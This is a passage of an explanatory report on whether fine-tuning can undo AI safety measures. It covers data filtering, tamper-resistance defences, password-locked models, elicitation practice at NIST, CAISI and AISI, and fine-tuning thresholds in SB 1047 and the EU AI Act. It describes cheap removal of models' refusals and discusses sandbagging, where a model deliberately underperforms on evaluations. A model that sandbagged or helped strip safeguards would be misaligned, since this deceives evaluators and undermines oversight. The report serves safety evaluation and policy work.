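The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related scientific text, over about 10,000 steps. The team reported that the models resisted throughout, and withstood more than ten times as much training as existing safeguards added after pre-training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly weakened representation rerouting, a safeguard the team called circuit breaking. This matters to a company that sells customization because most of its customers will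 train on unrelated text.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a run of ten thousand steps costs about $50 in computing time and that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. They assume that the 17 hours O'Brien and colleagues reported, on two chips, covered all four attacks. If each attack took 17 hours, each would cost $170 at the same price. Either way, the experiment tested the models against an attacker with less than $200 of computing time. Wallace and colleagues assumed at least $1 million for gpt-oss, about 5,000 times as much.

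The two teams also describe the end of the run differently. O'Brien and colleagues write that the models resisted up to 10,000 steps, while Maiwald and colleagues write that it takes up to 10,000 steps to recover the lost performance. If the models still lacked the knowledge at the end, this method needs more fine-tuning than the run used, but the run doesn't show whether another method would need less. If they had regained it, the amount of fine-tuning in the run is an upper limit on E*. Because the same number of steps can support opposite conclusions, a report has to state whether performance reached the target.

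Filtering also does little when someone gives the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote questions from 1,000 biology abstracts, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract before answering. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The team points out that someone who can find the right document has less need of the model. That is a good argument for questions of fact, but it is weaker if the model could plan an experiment from what it reads.

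Filtering training data has worked better in some projects than in others. Casper and colleagues reviewed the results and suggest that its effects last when developers remove whole fields of science or engineering. Filtering seems to work less well for narrow topics, or for tendencies such as toxicity. It appeared to make little difference to OpenAI's gpt-oss, which may also be because of how OpenAI carried it out, but OpenAI published too little about the filter for outsiders to tell.

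### Filtered models of genomes and proteins

Developers of biological models rely on filtering too. Evo 2 is an open-weight model that predicts DNA sequences, and its developers trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested whether fine-tuning could give the model the knowledge that filtering had kept out.

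Fine-tuning improved Evo 2's performance quickly in some cases, while in others a much longer run made no significant difference. On one task, predicting the effects of mutations in human viruses, the correlation between the model's predictions and laboratory results rose from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of a protein model whose developers had not filtered out such viruses. Wei and colleagues also found that Evo 2's internal activations held useful information about these viruses before any fine-tuning, so its poor output had made the filter look more thorough than it was.

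Comparing Evo 2 with a different kind of model doesn't show how much of the gap the tuning closed, because nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have done. Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own protein models in pairs, one with viral proteins in its data and one without, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They counted a filtered model as recovered when it matched the unfiltered model in its pair.

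Filtering hurt the larger models more, and undoing it also cost more for them. On the team's main test, recovery cost about $15 of computing time at 650 million parameters and between $47 and $79 at 3 billion. The range is wide because the team scored the largest model at only four points during training, and it caught up between two of them. The two smallest models had caught up by the first check, so the team has only an upper limit for them. At every size, recovery took at most 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the amount used in pre-training.

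Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could plausibly become a serious obstacle for much larger models, since it rose with model size. Their figures exclude the cost of finding suitable data, which is low for proteins because most protein data is public. In a field where the data is secret or scattered, finding it could cost much more than the computing.

### Why defences wear away

A developer that has already trained its model can't filter its training data without starting again, so many researchers try to add resistance to harmful fine-tuning afterwards. *A Few Steps Further*, published in May 2026, surveys fifteen such defences. Most try to stop the model from relearning harmful behaviour. The others let it learn but try to make its general ability collapse at the same time, so that the model is useless to the attacker.

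Many of these defences train the model against a rehearsal of the attack. The developer simulates a short fine-tuning run on the current weights θ, gets the attacked weights θ′, and adjusts the original to make θ′ less useful to the attacker. In symbols, the developer minimises

L(θ) + λR(θ′),

where L(θ) is the ordinary loss (a measure of error) that keeps the model safe and useful, R(θ′) is a penalty for a successful simulated attack, and λ sets how much that penalty counts. If the rehearsal lasts ten steps, the formula asks for good behaviour after ten steps and puts no condition on the eleventh.

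Other defences have similar limits. Some make refusals stable against small changes to the weights or activations, but an attacker can make large ones. Some scramble the features the model uses for harmful content, but further training can rebuild them. Others make the model lose other abilities as it improves at harmful tasks, but only training created that link, and more training can weaken it. After release, the attacker decides how long to train, and the developer can no longer correct the model when it moves outside the range the defence protects.

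To test this, the researchers applied six defences to four open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They attacked every combination at three intensities, for a total of 72 runs, and attacked undefended copies for comparison. Each run made three passes over the same 9,000 harmful examples, with 21 checks along the way. They measured harmfulness on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1.

Harmfulness rose between the start and end of all 72 runs, by 0.372 on average. The rises ranged from 0.022 to 0.520, so harmfulness barely increased under some defences. On Llama-3.1 at the highest intensity, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528. Anyone who checked only early in the attack could have credited those defences with protection that had almost disappeared by the end.

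One defence, called VAA, kept harmfulness below 0.07 throughout on the model Zephyr. But the defended Zephyr started with a general ability score of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended one, which is a large loss for its developer. Some other attacks succeeded but also reduced general ability. On Zephyr with a defence called CTRAP, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while general ability fell from 0.574 to 0.501, a loss an attacker would probably accept. VAA held up better in this respect on the model Qwen3, where general ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255, close to the level of guessing on a four-option test.

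The study used only one set of harmful examples and ran each attack only once. It also stopped training after three passes, so VAA might fail on Zephyr under longer training. The rise in StrongREJECT scores is mostly a return of compliance with harmful requests, and an attacker who wants to add new skills may need much more training.

On a hosted service, the provider decides how much training each customer may buy. If a defence holds for 1,000 training steps and the service allows only 500, the measured resistance is relevant to that service, provided that customers can't resubmit the tuned model for more training.

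### Whether training finds a model's ceiling

All these experiments measure how high a score rose, but an assessor wants to know how high it could have gone. One way to check a method is to try it on a model whose hidden ability is already known. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then fine-tuned the locked models without the password and compared their scores with the scores the locked models got when given the password.

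A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to restore the full ability. Training on one locked skill could also unlock others. When the researchers could only grade answers and had no demonstrations, reinforcement learning often worked too, but less reliably.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning can uncover an ability that a model has but doesn't show. However, the researchers created the lock themselves with a short course of training, and a weakness that arose in some other way might be harder to remove. Password locks also test the recovery of existing skills, and provide little evidence about how far training could improve a model's capabilities. If a locked model scores 70 with the password and 70 after tuning, the method has recovered everything that was hidden, but the result doesn't show whether better training would have produced 85.

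A training test can put a limit on misuse only if the testers are at least as good as the attackers they represent. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) makes this the central condition for assessing misuse. Testers inside a company may have an advantage, since they can remove the safety training and fine-tune the model when outsiders can't. They lose that advantage if someone steals the weights or the company publishes them. A hundred full-time specialists are probably more skilled than a lone terrorist, but they may not be more skilled than a state, and they can't match everyone who will ever download an open model.

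The comparison also becomes outdated as training methods improve, so a company that keeps the weights private has reason to repeat the test and restrict access if the result is worse.

A capable model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Fine-tuning should remove this if three conditions hold. First, the model must hold back on the training tasks as well as on the test, because training can't correct behaviour that doesn't appear during it. Second, the grader must be able to recognise poor effort, and any demonstrations must be at least as good as the model's best work. Third, training must find the better behaviour, and reinforcement learning can't reward a promising approach that the model never tries.

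These conditions are easiest to meet when a model is weaker than its testers. Human experts can write good demonstrations of a known laboratory method, but not of an attack that no human has thought of. A model that learns to copy experts may also perform only at their level. Barnett and Thiergart therefore doubt that fine-tuning can reveal superhuman abilities.

### What a failed attempt is worth

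Barnett and Thiergart describe a hacking evaluation whose result was correctly reported but was a poor guide to what the model could do. In that evaluation, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws. Another team then gave the same model better software for working through the problem, without changing its weights, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% within several attempts.

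They conclude that evaluations can't establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have elicited its best performance. They are right that testing can't prove such a limit, but a long and varied search that fails to find a capability is stronger evidence that the model lacks it than a short search is. How much stronger depends on what the testers tried, so they have to report their methods.

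Whether a single run succeeds can depend on chance. A number called the seed controls random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. If an attack works with one seed in ten, the chance that n independent runs all fail is 0.9ⁿ, which is 90% for one run, 59% for five and just under 5% for 29. Both the May 2026 study and the protein study used one seed for each model. Repeating runs also doesn't test methods that nobody tried. According to *A Few Steps Further*, a later paper by Qi and others showed that changing the seed, the training software or the data could overturn published claims for TAR and RepNoise.

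An attacker who makes several runs will keep the best model. O'Brien and colleagues plotted the average of four attacks with a band for the spread, which is normal scientific practice. But C*(M, B) is a maximum, so the best of the four matters more for estimating it.

An assessor who reports that a model withstood fine-tuning should therefore include:

- every training method tried, including those that failed, and whether any attack combined tuning with documents or tools
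- the range of settings searched, and whether the best result lay at the edge of that range, where going further might have done better
- the number of seeds for each method, with the best score as well as the average
- the score at regular points during training, along with a measure of general ability
- the same attack on a stripped version of the model, to show that the attack works at all
- the total effort in tokens and dollars, with the cost of data and staff listed separately

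The details of the recipes can stay confidential if publishing them would help an attacker.

The assessor should also double the effort and check whether the score changes. *A Few Steps Further* takes this check from older research on image classifiers, where Carlini and others noted that few realistic attackers can make 100 attempts but not 1,000. If doubling the training from $10,000 to $20,000 raises the best score from 31 to 44, the score is still rising, and the assessor shouldn't describe 44 as the model's limit. If doubling only raises it from 44 to 45 with several methods and many seeds, the assessor can reasonably stop, though someone may still publish a better method soon afterward.

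## What government testing institutes do

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test AI models for dangerous skills. CAISI, formerly the U.S. AI Safety Institute, is part of the standards agency NIST. Neither institute sells models, so neither has a commercial reason to stop looking too early. CAISI has advised developers to fine-tune models when measuring dangerous skills, but its published tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking describe no fine-tuning.

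### What NIST asks developers to assume

The advice is in the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as NIST AI 800-1. Following it is voluntary, unlike the testing duties in the EU's AI Act. The document is a second draft and seems not to have been finalized. The last event listed in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* is the end of public comments in March 2025.

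The guidelines cover models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public safety, and models that "could be easily modified" to do so. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards that block the dangerous skill. The scope therefore depends on C*(M, B) for some small budget B, but the institute doesn't say how small. It took the definition from a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The definition also requires at least tens of billions of parameters, which excludes the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models used in many tampering experiments.

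The institute recommends that developers testing a model get the best score they can "by adjusting prompts, software scaffolding, fine-tuning the model, or other means". Because of the "or", a developer that only wrote better prompts could claim to have followed this recommendation. The next one is stricter. If an attacker could put more effort or resources into the model than the evaluators did, the developer should allow for the difference when interpreting the score.

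The right allowance varies a great deal between models, as with the invented models X and Y from the tamper-resistance example. If evaluators spend $100 on tuning and an attacker spends $1,000, the allowance should be 2 points for X, which rises from 50 to 52, and 42 points for Y, which rises from 24 to 66. For hacking, the institute suggests using evidence to estimate how much a model might gain after release. The most direct evidence would come from tuning the model further.

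The institute also suggests a margin of safety, partly because attackers may learn how to "augment" a model after release. This margin can differ between models, and the institute recommends a larger one where the harm would be more severe or the estimate is less certain.

Another suggestion is that a developer with limited resources can assess chemical and biological risks by comparing its model with an older, better-studied one. If laboratory studies found that the older model gives dangerous help, and the new model scores much lower on questions about laboratory troubleshooting, the developer might conclude that the risk is manageable. This comparison works for the models as released, but further training could reverse their order, as it did for models A and B. The suggestion therefore brings back the problem that fine-tuning was meant to solve.

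### Customization in the NIST draft

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft includes a table of possible precautions, in which the institute tells developers to consider when it is appropriate to offer fine-tuning through an API (the interface through which customers' software uses a model). It warns that customers could train the model on data related to dangerous tasks or make it refuse less often.

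The institute seems to have put this more strongly before. A commentary by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quotes a warning in Practice 5.1 of the guidance that fine-tuning through an API "can significantly limit options to prevent jailbreaking". In the second draft, Practice 5.1 no longer contains that warning.

The software trade association SIIA (2024) also wanted fine-tuning assessed separately. In its comments on the first draft, it described a scale of access that places fine-tuning through an API between ordinary API access and access to the weights. In the second draft, the institute tells red teams to consider every level of access an attacker might have, from a limited API to the model's parameters, and to find the lowest level at which an attack succeeds.

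This may be the most useful test in the document for a company that sells fine-tuning. If the red team fails with ordinary access but succeeds once it can fine-tune, the company learns that the fine-tuning service creates the danger. It can then restrict that service without changing the rest of the product.

The institute also describes attackers in more detail than the company frameworks do. For biological and chemical weapons, it lists an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. Developers can assess the time, materials and AI skills each would have, including whether they could steal weights or fine-tune a model on private data. The institute gives no budgets, but it says government agencies can supply developers with suitable threat profiles. Agencies that investigate real attackers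 are better placed than an AI company to estimate B, though they may not be able to publish the figure.

### CAISI's own tests

CAISI (2026) tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It ran the model on cloud machines, so it had the weights and could have fine-tuned it. Instead, it used the developer's recommended settings and the standard agent in Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software. It also gave every model the same token budget on each benchmark.

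One benchmark had 285 difficult hacking challenges. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 32%, the same as OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini, while GPT-5.5 solved 71%. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's figure from a subset of the challenges.

The table compares the American institute's advice with what CAISI reported about this test.

| Point | Advice to developers in the NIST draft | CAISI's published account of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
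|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning before the test | One of several ways to get the best score | Not mentioned |
| Settings and software | Whatever gives the best performance | Developer's settings and a standard agent |
| Attackers with more resources than the testers | Allow for the difference | Not mentioned |
| Margin of safety | Consider leaving one | Not mentioned |

CAISI may have been following its own advice. In the NIST draft, the institute gives two reasons to control what a hacking test costs: to match what an attacker would pay and to compare models fairly. CAISI was comparing models, and it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American ones. In a comparison, equal treatment matters more than the highest possible score. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a later draft guide that also aims to make results reproducible,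 which is easier with standard settings than with a secret training recipe.

But a comparison of untuned models can't show how far apart they would be after tuning. CAISI's method makes it possible to see how much training would matter. It gives each model i a capability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and estimates the chance of success as

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

On the scale CAISI publishes, a model with 200 more points has three times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800 points and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 has 999. If DeepSeek solves a task one time in four, its odds are 1 to 3, so Opus's odds would be about 1 to 1 and it would solve the task about half the time. Fine-tuning that tripled DeepSeek's odds on every task would close the gap.

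Nobody has shown that an attacker could do this cheaply. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, which multiplied the odds of success by about 3.7. But that was one hacking test, and few attackers have Z.AI's resources. CAISI's points cover five fields, including mathematics and science, and training for hacking might not help with those.

CAISI's account of Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese open-weight model, doesn't mention fine-tuning either. CAISI tested the model in November 2025 and referred readers to its earlier DeepSeek report for the methods. Kimi K2 Thinking scored higher than gpt-oss on one hacking test, CVE-Bench (50.5% to 42.2%), but lower on another, Cybench (40.0% to 49.5%). Because the two tests rank the released models differently, neither result is a safe guide to how they would rank after fine-tuning.

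CAISI's 2025 DeepSeek report also noted that fine-tuned versions of Chinese models were spreading, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. By some measures, modified Chinese models on public sites outnumbered the contributions of the major American providers combined. The news report lists this under adoption, as a sign of the models' popularity.

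CAISI may fine-tune models in work for other agencies or in tests it doesn't publish. But its published scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking are best read as scores for the released models, C(M).

### Kimi K3 before and after release

The joint test of Kimi K3 in July 2026 illustrates how much an assessor can infer about a tuned variant from such a score. UK AISI and CAISI published their results on July 23, before the weights were due to be released, so they could not have trained the model themselves unless Moonshot gave them the weights early.

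CAISI reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The institutes also had models attack a simulated company network in a long series of steps, which included compromising the company's software supply chain and stealing data. According to TechInformed, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading American models averaged 28.5. The later steps are harder, so Kimi K3's average doesn't mean it did 60% of what the American models did.

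The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access to the network.

Since Kimi K3 was already willing to develop exploits, its scores are probably close to what a helpful-only version would get. They are also a lower bound on C*(M, B), so if 32% on ExploitBench is too dangerous, an assessor can conclude that without running a fine-tuning experiment.

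Even if Kimi K3's score of 32% is acceptable, the test doesn't show whether its score would still be acceptable after fine-tuning. Training on hacking puzzles hardly improved gpt-oss, but further post-training more than doubled GLM-5.2's score. A 30-point gain like Z.AI's would take Kimi K3 to 62%. This isn't a forecast, but the test gives no reason to rule it out.

In July the institutes ranked Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2. By August, Z.AI's further training had put GLM-5.3 well ahead of Kimi K3's July score, according to Z.AI's own figure. Kimi K3 did not receive the same training.

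### What the British institute adds

AISI has contributed both tools and prompts to published work on elicitation. The NIST draft cites joint British and American pilot studies in which models did better on DNA and protein tasks when they could run Python code and use bioinformatics software. AISI also supplied private prompt attacks for the study by Che and colleagues, in which fine-tuning usually matched or beat those attacks.

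In the Kimi K3 study, the institutes tested the American closed models with their system-level safeguards disabled, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Ordinary customers can't get this access. System-level safeguards are normally filters and monitors around a model, so turning them off doesn't remove refusals that the developer trained into the weights. If a closed model still refused part of a task, its score would understate its skill.

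How close an institute can get to C*(M, B) depends on the access it has.

| Access | What the institute can measure |
|---|---|
| Released version through an API | What an ordinary customer can get |
| Same model with outside filters off | The model's skill, less anything it still refuses |
| Helpful-only version | The skill it already has |
| The provider's fine-tuning service | A lower bound on what a paying customer could make |
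| The weights | A lower bound on what a thief or downloader could make |

An institute can fine-tune an open-weight model as soon as the weights are public, but it needs the company's agreement to fine-tune a closed one. Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing* reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026. Permission to test a model before release doesn't by itself include permission to train it, so an agreement would have to cover training separately.

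### Time, computing power and secrecy

Government testers often have little time. UK AISI and CAISI published their Kimi K3 results a week after the model became available. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) came out 22 days after that model's release, and the Kimi K2 Thinking results came out 36 days after release. A quick run to remove refusals would fit into any of these periods. Capability training like OpenAI's for gpt-oss requires training tasks, graders and repeated attempts, and would be hard to finish in a week. The U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledges that evaluators can't recreate, in a limited time, everything that attackers and security researchers will try after release.

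Large models also need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Park's *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (2026). At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone take up 5.6 terabytes, almost three times as much as Inkling's. Compression would reduce this, and a LoRA add-on would remove the need for most of the hardware used to update the weights, but the institute would still have to load the whole model and run it thousands of times during reinforcement learning.

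Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge an institute's work. Specialists in biological weapons may have information they can't share with an AI company, and the NIST draft recommends caution about publishing detailed threat scenarios. A training recipe that made a model good at giving weapons advice would be at least as sensitive, and the institute would also have to guard the resulting model.

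An institute could keep the fine-tuning recipe and the tuned model secret but publish the budget and the scores before and after tuning. For an open-weight model, it could do this without the developer's permission. Other developers would learn how much they might be missing when they test only the released version.

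## Fine-tuning in California's SB 1047 and the EU AI Act

NIST's advice is voluntary and doesn't specify which company should be responsible for a model after somebody else has fine-tuned it. California's legislature and the European Commission both tried to settle this, mainly based on how much computing power the fine-tuning used. The California bill, SB 1047, passed in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The EU's AI Act is in force, and the Commission has been able to enforce its rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026.

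Both texts measure computing power in operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Training one of the largest models takes 10^26 operations or more.

### What SB 1047 asked for before release

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", which took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. It required their developers to guard against "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A harm didn't count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so the bill partly addressed marginal risk.

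Before training began, the developer had to write a safety protocol with a procedure for testing whether the model, or "covered model derivatives" made from it, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The protocol had to describe in detail how the tests accounted for later modifications, including fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. In the earlier notation, this is close to requiring an estimate of C*(M, B), although the bill specified no budget B and required only "reasonable care".

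Before release, the developer had to:

- assess whether the model could reasonably cause or materially enable a critical harm
- record the tests in enough detail for someone else to repeat them
- take reasonable care to put safeguards in place against critical harm from the model and its derivatives
- take reasonable care that people could trace what the model and its derivatives did back to them

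SB 1047 would have barred a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

According to a California State Senate committee analysis, an early version of SB 1047 defined hazardous capabilities to include those that would appear only after fine-tuning. The final text dropped that definition and addressed fine-tuning less directly, through the concept of a derivative.

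Some duties in SB 1047 covered only the copies of a model that its developer controlled. For example, the developer had to be able to shut down those copies, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The duty to provide safeguards and the ban on risky releases had no such limit, so the developer of an open-weight model would have had to consider before release how other people might modify it. The bill also voided contract terms that shifted liability to customers in exchange for access to the model.

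If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or up to 30% for a later violation. If that compute cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million.

### Which fine-tuned models were derivatives

Unmodified copies of a covered model were derivatives, as were copies combined with other software. If someone fine-tuned a copy using at least 3×10^25 operations and at a cost of more than $10 million, the result was a new covered model and they became its developer, with all of a developer's duties. Otherwise, the original developer was supposed to remain responsible.

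Read literally, SB 1047 doesn't cover every fine-tuned copy of a model. The California Legislature defined a fine-tuned derivative as a copy tuned with no more than 3×10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. On that reading, the $10 million is a minimum, so a copy that somebody tuned for $200 isn't a derivative.

The law firm Foley & Lardner read the definition as covering copies tuned with less than 3×10^25 operations and didn't mention a minimum cost in that description. The table compares the two readings, assuming 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million, so $10 million buys 10^25.

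| Spent on fine-tuning | Operations | Literal reading | Without a minimum cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 2×10^20 | Apparently neither | Derivative |
| $5 million | 5×10^24 | Apparently neither | Derivative |
| $20 million | 2×10^25 | Derivative | Derivative |
| $40 million | 4×10^25 | New covered model | New covered model |

On the literal reading, a fine-tuned model counts as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost between $10 million and $30 million, which would leave out almost all fine-tuning. Lawmakers probably didn't intend this, and they instructed courts to interpret the bill liberally to serve its purposes, which favours the broader reading. Even on the literal reading, the developer's protocol had to cover cheap fine-tuning, because the bill's definition of a post-training modification had no minimum cost.

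Much cheaper computing would have created another gap. Someone who fine-tuned a model with 4×10^25 operations for $9 million would have made neither a derivative nor a new covered model. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the threshold for operations by regulation, but the bill allowed the dollar amounts to change only with inflation.

### The argument over derivatives

Critics mainly objected that the bill held a developer responsible for other people's work. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in *Fortune* in August 2024 that no developer can predict every use of its model, and that the threat of liability would make companies reluctant to release open models.

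Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that the bill would make large companies do the safety testing they had already promised to do. He also pointed to the $10 million threshold, which lawmakers added that August. Start-ups spending less than that to fine-tune an open model had no duties under the bill. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi made the same point about small developers and added that reasonable care is the ordinary standard in common law, so nobody would have had to prevent every harm.

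The $10 million threshold protects the start-up that does the fine-tuning, but Li was worried about the company whose model the start-up uses. The standard of reasonable care is a better reply to her because it doesn't require anyone to predict every use. Her objection is strong when someone turns a model into something its developer had no reason to expect, but weak when someone removes the model's refusals, which Zhan and colleagues had already done to GPT-4 for less than $245.

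Open-weight developers would still have faced a difficult choice, because if a model could do serious harm once its refusals were removed, reasonable care might have meant not releasing the weights. Whether that is a flaw in the bill depends on how dangerous the model is. For most 2024 models, careful testing would probably have been enough.

Newsom gave other reasons for vetoing the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it selected models by size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards even to a large model's basic functions.

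His first point applies to fine-tuning too. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of dangerous tasks is one way to produce a small, specialised model, and it can cost very little. But covering such models would have imposed duties on many more companies, which the bill's other critics feared.

### What SB 53 kept

A year later, on September 29, 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law by the same senator. It kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations, whistleblower protections and the duty to report serious safety incidents. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law dropped the shutdown requirement, the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and the category of derivatives.

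Lawmakers also considered keeping outside audits. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes a version of SB 53 in which auditors would have started checking in 2030 whether companies followed their own safety protocols. The final law does not require audits.

SB 53 mainly covers fine-tuning done by the model's developer. The developer's later training counts towards the threshold of 10^26 operations, and the developer must publish a new report when it releases a substantially modified version of a model. A customer who fine-tunes the model doesn't become a frontier developer unless the customer's own training is large enough to exceed that threshold.

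SB 53 doesn't require a company to test what its customers could turn a model into. A company can leave such tests out of its framework, but if it promises them there, it must run them. This is much weaker than SB 1047, which would have required a company's protocol to address fine-tuning explicitly.

### The EU's one-third line

Under the AI Act, the company that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the EU market is its provider. Providers have to document their models and respect copyright. Providers of the most advanced models also have to evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale risks to things like public health and security. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 operations.

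The EU AI Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider too. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest that this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

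If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The modified model's provider must notify the Commission and take on the full risk assessment duties. For other models, the new provider has duties only for the modification, such as documenting the new training data.

The Commission wanted the threshold to be equally strict for large and small models. Training on the same amount of data takes more operations in a larger model, so a threshold set at a fixed number of operations would allow much less extra training for a large model than for a small one.

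A modifier may not know how much compute was used to train the original model, since many companies don't publish it. A modifier who can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3×10^24. If the original actually took 10^27 operations, the normal cutoff would be a hundred times higher, so a start-up could become a provider only because it couldn't work out the original's training compute.

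The European Commission acknowledged in its 2025 guidelines that few modifications might reach the compute threshold at the time. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Since the underlying test is whether the model changed significantly, a modification that used little compute but made a model much more dangerous might qualify in principle. The Commission gives no measure other than compute for recognising a significant change.

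### Who modifies a hosted model

A company that sells hosted fine-tuning may not be able to use the one-third threshold to pass responsibility to its customers. In a footnote that gives fine-tuning through an API as its example, the European Commission writes that whether the provider or the customer has modified a model must be decided case by case, and that control over the weights may be an important factor. Since the provider keeps the weights, it might count as the modifier.

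If the provider counts as the modifier of the fine-tuned versions of its model, it would have to consider them in its risk assessment, however little compute each one took. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after pre-training as part of the same model's lifecycle, and expects the provider to assess systemic risk throughout, including before key decisions. Starting to sell fine-tuning looks like such a decision.

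The same rule covers a developer's own upgrades. Z.AI's GLM-5.3, which reportedly used GLM-5.2's base model, would apparently count as a later stage of the same model, so Z.AI would remain responsible for it regardless of any compute threshold.

### The two lines in numbers

If N is the number of operations used to train the original model, the lines are

California: 3×10^25, whatever the size of N

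EU: N / 3.

The two thresholds are equal when N is 9×10^25, just below the size at which SB 1047 began to apply. For every larger model, the EU's threshold is higher. The table leaves out SB 1047's separate cost conditions.

| Operations to train the original | SB 1047 line | As a share of the original | EU line | As a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 3×10^25 | 30% | 3.3×10^25 | 33% |
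| 3×10^26 | 3×10^25 | 10% | 10^26 | 33% |
| 10^27 | 3×10^25 | 3% | 3.3×10^26 | 33% |

For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the two rules set nearly the same threshold for modifications. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, a company that used 10^26 operations to modify it would have become a developer under California's rule but would be well below the EU's threshold.

Both thresholds are far above the compute used in the attacks described earlier. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so fine-tuning a hypothetical trillion-parameter model on 10 million tokens would take about 6×10^19 operations. If the model's original training took 10^26 operations, that is about 1/500,000 of either threshold. Qi and colleagues needed far fewer tokens, at most 25,000, to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals.

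Even OpenAI's worst-case attacker might have stayed below the EU's threshold. That threshold, a third of the computing time used to train gpt-oss-120b, would cost about $1.4 million to reach at the chip price assumed earlier. Wallace and colleagues had a seven-figure budget in mind, so an attacker with $1 million would stay below the threshold, while one with $5 million could exceed it. SB 1047 wouldn't have applied to gpt-oss, because its training cost far less than $100 million at the same chip price.

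The thresholds therefore allocate responsibility rather than set safety limits. A company that retrains a model with a third of the original computing power has the money and staff to test the result, and the original developer may know little about the retraining. Someone who spends $50 to remove a model's refusals can hardly be expected to run a biology evaluation, so it makes sense to leave that case to the original developer, but only if the developer tests for it.

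The European Commission drew its line for a related reason: it considers that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how modifications above the line change systemic risk. This suggests that the provider should foresee the effects of at least some smaller modifications, although the Commission doesn't say so. If the Commission meant all smaller modifications, the budget B for a model trained with 10^26 operations would be 3.3×10^25 operations, or about $33 million at the price used above, several times what OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss.

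This arrangement doesn't cover someone who tunes a model in private to build a weapon, because they aren't putting it on the market and won't file documents with the Commission. In that case, the provider's own testing before release matters most.

### What the Code of Practice asks evaluators to do

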